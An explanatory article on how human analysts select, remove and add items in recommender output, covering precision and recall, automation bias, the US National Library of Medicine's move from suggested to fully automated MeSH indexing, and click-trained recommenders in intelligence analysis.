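# How analysts select, remove and add items in a recommender's output

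## What it means to edit a recommender's list

A recommender is software that picks a limited set of items from a larger pool and proposes them, usually in ranked order. Most people know recommenders from shops and streaming services. Jugovac and Jannach (2017) note in their survey of the field, *Interacting with Recommenders*, that users of such services can often only inspect the proposals. Expert tools tend to allow more. "Analyst" here means anyone who has to answer for the final selection, such as an indexer choosing subject terms for a book, a reviewer choosing studies, a buyer choosing stock or an intelligence officer choosing sources. Analysts therefore need some way to change what the software proposed.

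At the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, for example, students upload their finished master's theses to an online archive. Annif, a program built by the National Library of Finland, then suggests a list of subject terms based on the text. The student accepts or rejects the terms and can add others, and university staff later check and correct the result, as Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2022) describe in *Annif and Finto AI*. The simplest screen for this kind of editing shows the suggested list (the items the software proposed, before anyone changes them), a tick box beside each item, and an empty field for adding more.

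An analyst can select an item to keep it, deselect an item to remove it, or add an item the recommender did not suggest. Any change to the recommender's proposal is an override, whether it is a removal, an addition or a replacement.

Deselecting removes wrong items from the list, but only adding can recover good items that the recommender missed. Either action can also do harm, because the analyst may add an item that does not belong or remove one that does. A correct suggestion is easy to remove by mistake when the analyst would not have thought of it, and such suggestions are part of the reason for having the tool. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which automatic tools assigned many bad terms but also supplied, on average, one term per document that human indexers had missed.

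Adding an item also takes more effort than deselecting one, because the analyst has to go back to the pool, or to memory, and search without any cue on the screen. Deselecting only requires judging an item that is already displayed.

### Precision, recall and a worked example

Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of listed items that belong on the list. Recall is the share of items belonging on the list that appear on it.

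Suppose 12 items belong in a report. The recommender lists 20 items, 9 of which belong. The analyst removes 8 of the 11 that don't belong, mistakenly removes 1 that does, and adds 1 of the 3 that the recommender missed.

| | Suggested list | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 20 | 12 |
| Listed items that belong | 9 | 9 |
| Listed items that do not belong | 11 | 3 |
| Items missing | 3 | 3 |
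| Precision | 45% | 75% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |

Nine of the analyst's ten changes were correct, but recall has not changed. The list is much cleaner and quicker to read, but it is missing three good items, the same number as before: two that nobody found and one that the analyst removed. Removing wrong items does not affect recall, which rises only if the analyst adds more good items than they remove.

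The general relation is

final recall = r·k + (1 − r)·a

where r is the recommender's recall, k is the share of good suggestions that the analyst keeps, and a is the share of missed items that the analyst adds. In the example r is 0.75, k is 8/9 and a is 1/3, which gives 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.75.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the same relation in terms of failures, for a specialist reading breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The reader's chance of missing a cancer is a weighted average of the chance of missing it when the software has marked it and the chance of missing it when the software has not. If these chances are 1 − k and 1 − a, with weights r and 1 − r, subtracting the weighted average from 1 gives the recall formula.

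Editing raises recall only if (1 − r)·a exceeds r·(1 − k), where r is the recommender's recall, a is the share of missed items the analyst adds, and k is the share of good suggestions the analyst keeps. If r is 75%, an analyst who discards one good suggestion in nine must add a third of the missed items to keep recall from falling. If r is 90%, the same analyst must add all of them. So as recommenders improve, editing can raise recall by less and lower it by more, unless analysts also become more careful about what they delete.

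The formula can also be written as a + r·(k − a). The gap between k and a then measures how much the final list depends on the recommender. Even if the recommender found everything, the final recall could not exceed k, the share of good suggestions that the analyst keeps. Strigini and his co-authors illustrate the gap with an example that uses invented but realistic numbers. Readers catch easy cancers almost as often without a mark as with one, so a tenfold cut in the software's misses on easy cases lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, although only a tenth of the cancers are difficult. A developer who wants better final lists should therefore work on the items that analysts do not find by themselves.

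Strigini and colleagues warn against assuming that *a* is simply the analyst's ordinary skill at finding things, because people may perform differently on the cases a machine misses than they would with no machine. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, suggest how this could happen. People may cut their own search short, or start to demand stronger evidence for items the machine did not flag. False prompts also take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search for everything else. On this account, laziness or "complacency" is too simple an explanation, since an analyst who distrusts the tool can still lose time dismissing its false prompts.

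Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement is reason to reject it. It causes errors of commission, such as keeping a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an item because the machine did not suggest it.

Commission errors lower the precision of the final list, and omission errors lower *a*. There is evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The effect on *a* can be large. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell et al., 2017) found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

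Deferring to the recommender does not always lower recall, though. In the example, an analyst who accepted the whole suggested list and added nothing would also finish with a recall of 75%, but precision would stay at 45%.

### Degrees of control

Designers can give the same suggestions to an analyst in ways that leave more or less of the selection in human hands. From most control to least, the main arrangements are:

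1. Suggestions on request. The analyst works alone and calls up the list only when it seems useful.
2. An unticked list. The suggestions appear unasked, but none enters the report until the analyst ticks it.
3. A pre-ticked list. Every suggestion enters the report unless the analyst removes it.
4. First-line automation with revision. The machine makes the first full selection and a person revises it.
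5. Full automation with spot checks. The machine's selection goes out as it stands, and people examine a sample.

The large step is from the unticked to the pre-ticked list, because it changes what happens to items the analyst skips. If a tired analyst skips a good suggestion on an unticked list, it is lost and k falls. On a pre-ticked list, skipped suggestions stay in, whether they are right or wrong. The border between a pre-ticked list and first-line automation is less sharp, but under first-line automation the analyst corrects a complete draft instead of composing a selection. Under full automation, k is 1 and a is 0 for every list that nobody checks, so the final recall is the recommender's.

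If analysts see suggestions only when they ask for them, they may not ask. Golub and colleagues report that by 2008, indexers at the US National Library of Medicine consulted their suggestion tool for about 40% of the medical articles they indexed for the MEDLINE database. In Kunar's (2022) study, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 20 students searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. When the students could choose whether to see the software's prompts, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. None had training in reading mammograms, so the figure may not carry over to radiologists.

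In all five arrangements, it also matters when analysts see the machine's list. In a second experiment, Kunar compared prompts that appeared with the image against prompts that appeared only after the participant had searched it unaided. Searching first reduced misses overall and did not increase false alarms. That seems to favour making analysts draft their own list before they see the machine's, though the draft is only independent if they do it properly. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar also discusses, people covered less of the image in their first search when they knew that prompts would follow than when they expected none.

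Under any arrangement, the controls must affect the recommender's output. Jugovac and Jannach describe a study in which one group could give a recommender feedback that the system then did not use. That group was less satisfied than people who could not give feedback at all.

### Measuring whether the edited list is better

The worked example assumes that somebody knows which twelve items belong. Usually nobody knows for certain, so any claim about report quality (how accurate, complete, well sourced and useful the report is) depends on how the evaluator measured it.

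The easiest method is to compare a list with a reference list that experts drew up in advance. This gives precision and recall, which researchers often combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The suggested list in the example has an F1 of 0.56 and the edited list 0.75. For comparison, Suominen and colleagues report scores of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for Annif's top five suggestions on most of their test collections. The method's weakness is the reference list, because indexers often disagree. Golub and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of agreement between indexers, in which consistency ranged from 4% to 84% and only 18 studies found more than 50%. Where experts differ that much, an analyst can add a good item and have it counted as an error because the reference lacks it. Golub's group recommends that professional indexers, subject experts and end users each assign terms, and that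 senior indexers then review the pooled list, remove mistakes and add what everybody missed. This is laborious, but it gives a term that only one person or program proposed a chance of being judged correct.

Evaluators can instead ask experts to rate finished lists without telling them who or what made each one. The National Library of Finland did this at a 2019 workshop, where 48 participants, mostly librarians and information specialists, rated sets of subject terms for 50 documents. Each document had more than ten sets on average, some made by people and some by versions of Annif. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best version of Annif scored around 3, and people working alone scored between 3.5 and 4. Sets that people made with Annif's help scored in between, but these people were lay indexers, so the result is weak evidence of what a professional would do with the same suggestions.

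Later outcomes, such as whether searchers find the document or whether the patient turns out to have cancer, are closest to what the reader of a report cares about. They are also slow and noisy. A cancer that a radiologist missed is found only at a later scan or when symptoms appear. Suominen and colleagues have not yet evaluated their indexing by its effect on library searches, because too many other things influence what a search returns.

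Many organisations track the share of suggestions that analysts accept, which is easier to measure than quality but a poor substitute for it. At Jyväskylä, the final subject terms have grown somewhat more similar to Annif's suggestions over successive versions, which Suominen's team takes as a sign that the suggestions have become more acceptable. The team may well be right, but acceptance would also rise if students and staff had become less inclined to question the suggestions, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

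A fair test measures the analyst alone, the recommender alone, and the two together. Comparing the pair with the analyst alone shows whether the tool helps the analyst, and comparing the pair with the recommender alone shows whether the analyst's changes improve the raw output. In the Finnish workshop, assisted indexing looked better than Annif alone but worse than people working without Annif, so leaving out either comparison would have been misleading.

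Few experiments measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, found a similar shortfall of 0.23 for mostly older, non-generative systems. In that analysis, combinations gained where people alone were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better.

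These averages cover many kinds of task besides editing lists, and the underlying results vary enormously, so the averages cannot show whether a particular group of analysts improves a particular recommender's output. But they are a reason not to assume that an expert's changes are improvements just because the expert saw the recommender's full output first.

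## Medical indexing: from suggestions to automation, 2002 to 2026

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) began giving its indexers machine suggestions for index terms in 2002, and over the next twenty years it automated nearly all of the selection. NLM runs MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles that most people search through PubMed. Articles in MEDLINE are labelled with terms from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), so a search for the MeSH term for heart attack finds relevant papers whatever wording they use. In *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, Krithara, Mork and colleagues (2023) trace the vocabulary's growth from 4,300 terms in 1960 to more than 30,000 in 2022. Mork, an NLM researcher, helped build the software whose history they describe.

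Human indexers read the full article and usually assigned 10 to 15 terms. These included check tags, a small group of terms that record whether the subjects were humans or animals, their sex, and their age groups. Many searchers filter by check tags, so a missing tag can hide an article from people who need it.

The suggestions came from a program called the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), which worked from an article's title and abstract. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) describes its components. One matched phrases in the text to medical concepts, and those concepts to the nearest MeSH terms. Another found the most similar articles already in the database and collected their MeSH terms. By 2014 a machine-learning component also handled twelve of the most common check tags. MTI merged the results into a single ranked list, then applied rules that added or removed particular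 terms. The human indexer could open the list or ignore it, and could pick terms from it, reject them and add others.

### Long lists made indexers doubt their own work

MTI's developers made the early lists long, favouring recall over precision, because they expected indexers to pick out the terms they wanted. In 2007, the first year for which NLM kept statistics, precision was 30% and recall 52%, measured against the terms that indexers finally chose. Articles in a large later MEDLINE collection carry about 12.7 terms on average. If that also held in 2007, a typical list had about 22 terms, of which 6 or 7 were right and 15 were wrong.

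Around 2010 the developers learned from the indexers that these lists were slowing indexing down. According to Krithara and colleagues, an indexer who saw an unexpected term could not be sure whether MTI had made a bad suggestion or the indexer had missed something, without checking the article again. An obviously wrong suggestion is quick to remove, but a plausible wrong one could require rereading part of the article.

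NLM then adjusted MTI to produce shorter lists with fewer wrong terms. Precision rose almost immediately from 30% to 50%, and reached 60% by 2014. Recall was 56% in 2014, no lower than at the start of the period. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the 2014 list had about 12 terms, 7 right and 5 wrong. Indexers were seeing about ten fewer wrong suggestions per article and slightly more right ones.

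Mork and colleagues report that indexers also consulted MTI more often, for 15.75% of articles in 2002 and 62.44% in 2014. NLM paid its contract indexers by the article, so they had little reason to open a list that wasted their time. Some experienced indexers still rarely opened it because they worked faster without it. Staff also had the impression that MTI helped new indexers become productive sooner by showing them terms they did not yet know.

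The shorter lists are unlikely to explain the whole increase in use. Use was already rising before the change, and Golub and colleagues put it at about 40% by 2008, when precision was still around 30%. MTI also improved in other ways after 2010, and NLM did not run a trial in which some indexers kept the long lists. The figures measure how often indexers looked at the suggestions, which is weak evidence of how many they kept. The indexers' own explanation of what slowed them down is better evidence that long lists did harm.

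### From first-line indexing to full automation

Indexers had noticed that MTI did particularly well on certain journals. In 2011 NLM made it the first-line indexer for 14 of them. An indexer added the terms MTI had missed and removed wrong ones, much as an experienced indexer would correct a novice's work. The record then went through the usual review.

The programme had grown to 230 journals by 2014, but these supplied only 4% of articles (27,068 of the 673,125 that Mork and colleagues counted for that indexing year). On these journals, the software's terms appeared to agree with an indexer's about as well as two indexers' terms agree with each other. Consistency, measured as the number of terms both chose divided by the number either chose, was 54% for first-line indexing, compared with 55% between human indexers in a 1983 study and 41% for MTI across all journals.

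That comparison is biased in MTI's favor. NLM had picked the journals because MTI did well on them. The human indexers also produced their terms by revising MTI's selection, whereas the indexers in the 1983 study had not started from each other's lists. Some of the agreement may come from terms that nobody bothered to change.

NLM then reduced the indexers' role in stages. From 2017, under MTI Review, indexers still checked every article from the participating journals, but only against its title and abstract. This let NLM see how well the software would index a journal on its own. In late 2019, NLM began piloting full automation on eight journals, using a version called MTI Automatic (MTIA). The software indexed 40% of journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022.

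NLM made the change mainly because people could not keep up. MEDLINE was adding almost 1.3 million articles a year by 2021, while budgets had flattened. On January 4, 2021, 576,735 articles were waiting for terms, and articles that people indexed in full took an average of 145 days that fiscal year. A later talk in the *NLM Office Hours* (2024) series put the backlog's peak at more than 850,000. Automation cleared the backlog and cut the time to index an article to less than 24 hours.

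This delay matters when judging the quality of machine indexing, because an article with no MeSH terms does not appear in a MeSH search. In 2021, a month-old article would often have had no terms if a machine had not assigned them. This argument for machine indexing is weaker for someone searching the same articles years later, when the delay no longer matters but the errors may remain.

### Why the official scores looked so good

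Once people stopped checking most records, NLM's routine statistics became much less informative. Krithara and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.99 for MTIA. Under MTI Review, where people checked every article, the same indexing method scored about 0.88. The authors think that the sampling of MTIA's output probably gave it a false boost, since curators never looked at the vast majority of its records. (Curators are the former indexers who now review the software's work.)

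Even when curators review every article, the software's scores can be too high. In a September 2022 session of the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Office Hours* (2022), Susan Schmidt of NLM's Index Section presented results from about 20,000 articles that curators had reviewed after MTIA indexed them. Precision was about 94% and recall 86%. NLM had also run the software on about 500,000 articles that people had indexed without automation. Speaking from memory at the same session, Mork said precision on those articles was about 80% and recall between 52% and 60%.

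NLM attributes the low recall to MTIA having only the title and abstract, while human indexers had used the full text. Authors often give the sex and age of their subjects only in the methods section or in a table, so the software missed many check tags. Curators who judge its work by the abstract will not notice those omissions either. The curators also started from a finished list, and people who do so tend to find fewer missing items than people who search for themselves. NLM's figures cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the 86% measures how much curators added to the software's list and is weak evidence of how much a good indexer would have found.

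### What the 2022 system missed

Librarians outside NLM soon began testing MTIA. Their studies looked at different kinds of error, and only one compared MTIA with human indexing.

The broadest test is *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025), by four Canadian librarians. They took 998 articles that MTIA had indexed in February and March 2023 and excluded 287 that had too little information or fell outside clinical health science. For each of the remaining 711, two librarians independently wrote down the main concepts without seeing the MeSH terms MTIA had assigned, then compared their concepts with those terms.

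They judged the indexing adequate for 377 articles (53%) and deficient for 334 (47%). The most common fault, found in 307 articles (43% of the total), was that an important concept had no term. For example, a Canadian study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and other cardiovascular events had no term for cardiovascular disease. In 68 articles, MTIA had used a general term although a more precise one existed.

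The team also noticed odd additions but did not count them systematically. An article that abbreviated "chronic urticaria" as CU received the term for copper. A study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia received the term for newborn infants, probably because most MEDLINE articles on undernutrition in Ethiopia concern infants and MTIA took terms from similar articles. A paper on patients without cancer was indexed under cancer.

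The study establishes that a careful searcher using only MeSH terms would have missed many relevant articles, but the 47% does not measure how often MTIA did worse than people. The librarians did not assess any human-indexed articles, and they point out that they are not trained indexers. They also did not have to agree first on what an article's main concepts were. Human indexers disagree so often that some of their records would certainly have failed the same test.

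*Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) did compare the software with human indexers, on a narrower question. Researchers who want only human studies often use a filter that removes any record with an animal term but no "Humans" tag. If an indexer or a program omits the tag, the filter can discard a human study without anyone noticing. The filter is part of a widely used search strategy from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

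Askin and colleagues ran that strategy on articles published in 2021 and 2022 and sorted the records that the filter discarded by indexing method. Two reviewers then screened each record for human studies. They found them in 4.2% of the discarded records that software alone had indexed, 2.3% of those where people had reviewed the software's terms, and 2.2% of those that people alone had indexed.

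The difference was much larger for clinical randomised trials in people, the studies that the search strategy is meant to find. They made up 1.38% of the discarded records in the automated group and 0.20% in the human group, nearly a sevenfold difference, although the human group contained only five such trials. One cause was that MTIA responded to words regardless of their role in the abstract. Of the 205 studies in people that it mislabelled, 32 were probably mislabelled because they mentioned earlier work on animals. The reviewers found no such cases among the human-indexed records.

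The similarity between reviewed and fully human-indexed records is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the two. But NLM did not choose at random which records to review, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty. The percentages are also all shares of the discarded records. Calculating the share of all human studies that a searcher would lose would require knowing how many the filter let through.

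A third study, Wilson's *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (2025), looked at incorrectly assigned terms. It checked all 1,705 records to which NLM's software had assigned the term for apple trees without human review. In 135 of them (7.9%), the article had nothing to do with apples. Eighty of these articles used the word in a figure of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 contained it in a name, most often that of the company Apple, and one mentioned Isaac Newton.

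Wilson chose the word because it invites this kind of mistake, so the 7.9% can't be generalized to all MeSH terms. Wrongly adding the apple term is also fairly harmless for most searchers, who can skip an irrelevant result in seconds. An error does more harm when the wrong term replaces a right one. Wilson found a cancer editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" that was indexed with the terms for football and athletic performance and none for cancer.

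### MTIX, the neural system

In April 2024 NLM replaced MTIA with a neural network called MTIX. MTIA had relied mainly on a dictionary of words and phrases that triggered particular terms, along with hundreds of handwritten rules. For example, the word "patient" triggered the Humans tag except in veterinary journals. MTIX was trained on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022. It uses an article's title, abstract, journal name and dates to estimate which terms are likely to fit.

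Human indexers who had read the full text assigned the terms to the articles used to train MTIX. MTIX has no access to the full text, but it can sometimes predict a term for something the abstract never mentions, because indexers usually assigned that term to articles with similar abstracts.

NLM tested both systems on tens of thousands of articles with human indexing. Precision barely moved, from 74% to 76%, while recall jumped from 49% to 72%. MTIA had usually assigned 7 or 8 terms per article, and MTIX assigns about 13, close to the number that people used to choose. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) breaks down the F1 scores:

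| Type of term | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 58% | 74% |
| Check tags | 62% | 87% |
| Publication types, such as "clinical trial" | 67% | 88% |

These scores count any departure from the original indexer's choice as an error. NLM asked indexers to examine the disagreements in 185 articles, using the full text. Nearly two thirds of the terms that MTIX had added were equivalent to the original indexing or better, and only 12% were plainly wrong. Nearly two thirds of the terms that it had left out were real omissions.

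When NLM counted the equivalent and better terms as correct, precision on this set rose from 72% to 88%, but recall rose only from 67% to 69%. Most of the terms MTIX had apparently added in error were therefore defensible, while most of its apparent omissions were real. NLM was assessing its own system on a small set of articles, but it had no obvious reason to invent the omissions.

Wilson's apple study provides a small independent check of MTIX, which had indexed 82 of the 1,705 records and used the apple term correctly in all of them. At the 5% to 6% error rate Wilson found for recent articles, we would expect four or five mistakes. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) attributes all 135 errors to MTIX, but Wilson's data show that MTIX made none of them.

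### What people still check

According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, roughly a third of the articles that the software indexes also go to a human curator. NLM chooses these articles by their importance to searchers. Curators look at clinical trials, systematic reviews and articles involving genes or proteins, and they check new MeSH terms that the software may be misusing. They also review random samples, which totaled 100 articles a day in 2023. When they find an error that is likely to recur, the developers can adjust the software and correct other records that the error affected.

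The way articles are chosen for review can miss some that need it. In a June 2024 session of *NLM Office Hours* (2024), Alex Sticco, who leads the automation team at the National Library of Medicine, explained that an article goes to a curator if the software or the publisher has given it certain terms. A clinical trial that both have labelled correctly will therefore be reviewed, while one that neither has labelled may not be, even though it needs review more. The random samples should catch some of these cases, but they include only 100 articles a day, and more than a million arrive each year.

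Curators also seem to remove more terms than they add. *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026) cites a message on a librarians' mailing list explaining that curators generally do not add missing headings outside a narrow set, and that they leave existing terms in place unless they are sure the terms are wrong. This is a sensible way to get through a large volume of work, but it means that human effort goes mostly into precision, which is already high in NLM's own tests, and much less into recall, where MTIX is weaker.

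In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) downloaded all 25,439 records that PubMed added over five days, then downloaded them again over time to see what changed. 1,084 records went from "automated" to "curated", and the MeSH terms changed in 23% of these. Another 110 went to full human indexing, and the terms changed in all of them. People altered the terms of about 360 records, or 1.4% of the total. The rate for MEDLINE must be higher, because PubMed also contains articles that NLM does not index.

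Curators made no changes to the terms in about three quarters of the records they reviewed. MTIX may have been right in all of those cases, or curators may have kept some terms because they were told to leave doubtful ones in place. An independent indexer would have to index a sample of these records from scratch to find out.

NLM also relies on users to report mistakes. Schmidt said in 2022 that NLM had received 147 reports of possible indexing errors since the start of 2021, out of more than 2 million indexed articles. This is weak evidence of quality, because searchers can report an irrelevant article in their results, such as one about Apple computers among papers on fruit, but usually don't know when a relevant one is missing.

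### Does MTIX match human indexers?

In October 2026 Askin and colleagues published their follow-up on the human-studies filter. They used the same search strategy and definition of a human study as before, on records that MTIX had indexed between May and December 2024. Of 2,285 records that the filter had removed, 25 were human studies.

| Who or what chose the terms | Discarded records checked | Human studies among them | Share |
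|---|---|---|---|
| Human indexers | 2,517 | 56 | 2.2% |
| Software, with human review | 3,062 | 69 | 2.3% |
| MTIA alone | 4,865 | 205 | 4.2% |
| MTIX alone | 2,285 | 25 | 1.1% |

MTIX's error rate on this test was about a quarter of MTIA's and half that of the human indexers. The difference between 1.1% and 2.2% is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size, but the samples contain different articles from different years, and the mix of studies may have changed. Curators may also have lowered MTIX's error rate by restoring missing Humans tags before the test, since the filter would no longer have discarded those records. Searchers use the finished record, so it hardly matters to them whether MTIX or a curator supplied the tag.

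Three months earlier, Giustini and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion, that MTIX was not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. Their scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a subject, covers 64 publications on MTI and its successors. The two findings are compatible, mainly because they concern different things.

Askin's team tested MTIX on one distinction, between human and animal studies, which is about the easiest it could face. Abstracts usually make clear whether the subjects were people or animals, and human indexers applied the Humans and Animals tags very consistently, so the training data were good. In NLM's own tests, MTIX scored an F1 of 96% on Humans and 92% on Animals.

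Giustini and colleagues asked about the whole vocabulary, where MTIX's results are more mixed. It does worse on newborns, adolescents, young adults and people over 80, probably because abstracts often do not give exact ages. It is also weaker on subheadings, the qualifiers that show which aspect of a subject an article covers. Human indexers chose these inconsistently, and a system trained on their choices cannot easily do better. A program can assign one important tag better than people do and still omit a quarter or more of the terms they would have chosen overall.

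The review also rests largely on older evidence. Its main searches were run in January 2025, nine months after MTIX came into use, and most of the 64 publications deal with earlier systems. As is normal for a scoping review, it does not formally grade the quality of the studies. It also reports that about a third of records still need human curation to correct inaccuracies and missed concepts. NLM's figure, however, is for records that people review, chosen by their importance to searchers, and Garlock and Amar-Zifkin's data suggest that reviewers leave most of them unchanged.

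Neither publication establishes how often MTIX leaves out an article's main subject, which was MTIA's worst fault. Amar-Zifkin's study could be repeated on MTIX records to find out, with human-indexed articles mixed in and the librarians unaware of which were which. Judging by NLM's figures, MTIX would probably do much better than MTIA. It is harder to guess whether it would beat the human indexers, because they had the full text and some study populations are named only there. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues mention an epilepsy study that is indexed under the term for Black or African American people, although they are not mentioned in its title or abstract.

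Better software has not repaired the older records either. Askin and colleagues found that some of MTIA's errors were still uncorrected years later, and hundreds of evidence reviews used the Cochrane strategy while MTIA was in operation. Nobody knows how many relevant studies those reviews missed. NLM has considered running MTIX over the old records, but this could overwrite curators' corrections. It would also make past searches harder to reproduce, because the same search would return different articles.

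New subjects are another problem, which automation has made worse. When NLM adds a term to MeSH, MTIX needs many examples of articles with and without the term before it can learn to use it. Human indexers used to produce those examples in their ordinary work, but now hardly anyone does. When MTIX came into use, NLM used word matching and handwritten rules for new terms, much as MTIA had, while it looked for other ways to produce training data. One plan was for curators to index small sets of articles by hand, including articles to which a new term might seem to apply but does not.

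## Intelligence and financial analysts: suggested sources, questions and draft text

A medical indexer who doubts a suggested list can check it against the article. An intelligence analyst often has nothing similar to check against, because the recommender determines which reports the analyst reads. If it leaves out an important report, the analyst may never learn that the report exists.

In 2022 the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre at North Carolina State University, challenged researchers to automate a daily report tailored to each US intelligence worker and modelled on the President's Daily Brief. Stray (2023) points out in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* that software must first pick a few items for such a report from a large pool, whether or not the analyst has searched for them. Unless the analyst also searched the pool independently, *a* in the recall formula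 (the share of missed items that the analyst adds) would be close to zero, and the final recall could hardly exceed the recommender's.

### When the recommender learns from clicks

Software cannot directly measure what an analyst needs to know, so most recommenders learn from behaviour such as clicks, likes and reading time, which can bias what they show. People click more on items near the top of a list, even when items further down are just as relevant. If the software treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it will rank the same items highly for the next analyst, and items can stay near the top simply because they started there. A group of analysts may end up reading the same few reports.

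Developers know how to correct for this, for example by estimating how often people would click an item if it appeared elsewhere in the list. It is harder to correct for the difference between a report that attracts clicks and one that is worth reading. Reading a lot about a topic may also convince analysts that it matters, so they click on more of it and the recommender supplies more. Simulations often produce this narrowing, but they typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen. The evidence from real platforms is thinner. Stray cites studies that paid people to give up social media for several weeks and found effects on polarisation in both directions.

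In intelligence work, the same loop could affect what agencies collect. Stray draws on Paul Pillar's account of US intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pillar argued that agencies cannot investigate everything, and that policymakers kept urging them to investigate the same few topics. The number of reports that resulted made those topics seem a bigger problem than they were. A recommender that kept steering analysts towards one topic could have a similar effect without any political pressure. Analysts' conclusions influence what agencies collect next, and an analyst can't add a report to the list if nobody collected the information for it.

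Stray doubts that giving analysts more settings to adjust would solve this. Few people use such controls, and those who do must first notice the bias. A way for analysts to ask for evidence against their current view might still be useful.

Stray mainly proposes that people rate a sample of the recommender's output against professional standards of analysis. Developers could use the ratings to compare versions of the system before release. They could also train a model to predict an item's rating and use the prediction in ranking, much as YouTube and Facebook already do with user surveys.

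The argument for this is based on experience with social media, and Stray has not tested it on analysts. Skilled raters are expensive, so ratings will always be much scarcer than clicks. Rating reports one at a time could also miss the most important fault here, which is omission, since ten good reports may leave out an eleventh that contradicts them. Stray suggests that raters might judge the whole set instead, but they can only penalize an omission if they know what else was in the pool.

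### Do highly rated reports turn out to be right?

Training on ratings makes sense only if the ratings measure something useful. One possible rating scale is based on the US intelligence community's nine standards for analysis, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) applied seven of the nine standards to 105 reports from a training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. They then checked whether the events the trainees had forecast happened.

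Reports whose predictions came true had scored higher than reports whose predictions failed or that gave odds of 50-50. But the scores correlated only weakly with the accuracy of trainees' probabilities. This modestly supports training a recommender on such ratings. Able trainees may both write more careful reports and predict better, so favouring reports that look careful may help less than the correlation suggests.

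The ratings would also take a lot of work to produce. Manger and van der Weide cite earlier research in which individual raters agreed poorly on this scale, while groups of three gave reliable scores. Their own two raters agreed well, but only after practising on 15 reports and refining their instructions twice.

A second candidate takes more account of how the analyst worked. Daniel Zelik, Emily Patterson and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, drew on studies of professional intelligence analysts to define analytic rigour by eight attributes:

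| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | Whether the analyst considered several explanations |
| Information search | How widely and deeply the analyst looked for evidence |
| Information validation | Whether the analyst checked the evidence against other sources |
| Stance analysis | Whether the analyst looked into the sources' viewpoints and biases |
| Sensitivity analysis | Whether the conclusion would survive if key sources proved wrong |
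| Specialist collaboration | Whether the analyst consulted experts |
| Information synthesis | Whether the analyst interpreted the evidence or merely listed it |
| Explanation critiquing | Whether other people challenged the reasoning |

How much of each is enough depends on the situation. An analyst with an hour to answer a minor question shouldn't do everything in the table.

*When Is Analysis Sufficient?* (Zelik, Patterson and Woods, 2007) describes an experiment that illustrates how hard it is to judge rigour from a finished report. Nine professional analysts, acting as supervisors, compared two reports on liquefied natural gas that were presented as the work of junior colleagues. The researchers had designed one to reflect thorough work and the other shallow work. After reading only the reports, six of the nine judged the thorough analyst more rigorous. They then saw records of each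 analyst's searches, key documents, hypotheses and consultations, and five of them changed their minds. Three switched to the thorough analyst and two switched away, so the total rose only from six to seven. The records changed most of the judgements but didn't make them much more accurate, at least by the standard the researchers had built into the materials.

Nearly all the participants valued having a chart in a briefing, though most recognised that the one they saw did not address the question. One said that the report with charts "looked a little more rigorous". Software that produces polished text and charts could therefore make shallow research harder to spot.

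*The Evolution of User Experiences and Interfaces for Delivering Context-Aware Recommendations* (Fouse, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) describes a web application that used the eight attributes and recommended additions to an analyst's work. Such a tool might prompt an analyst who had considered only one explanation to look for another. That could raise *a*, because the prompt directs the analyst's attention to what is missing even if the software has not found it.

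The team developed the application in two rounds and evaluated it with specialists, using interviews, card-sorting exercises and step-by-step walkthroughs. They concluded that the recommendations had to adapt as analysts moved between gathering information and making sense of it. They also found that constantly displaying the rigour assessment distracted people and encouraged them to treat it as a measure of their performance. This is a serious flaw in a tool meant to improve judgement, because analysts who think they are being graded have a reason to follow the software's recommendations whether or not they help.

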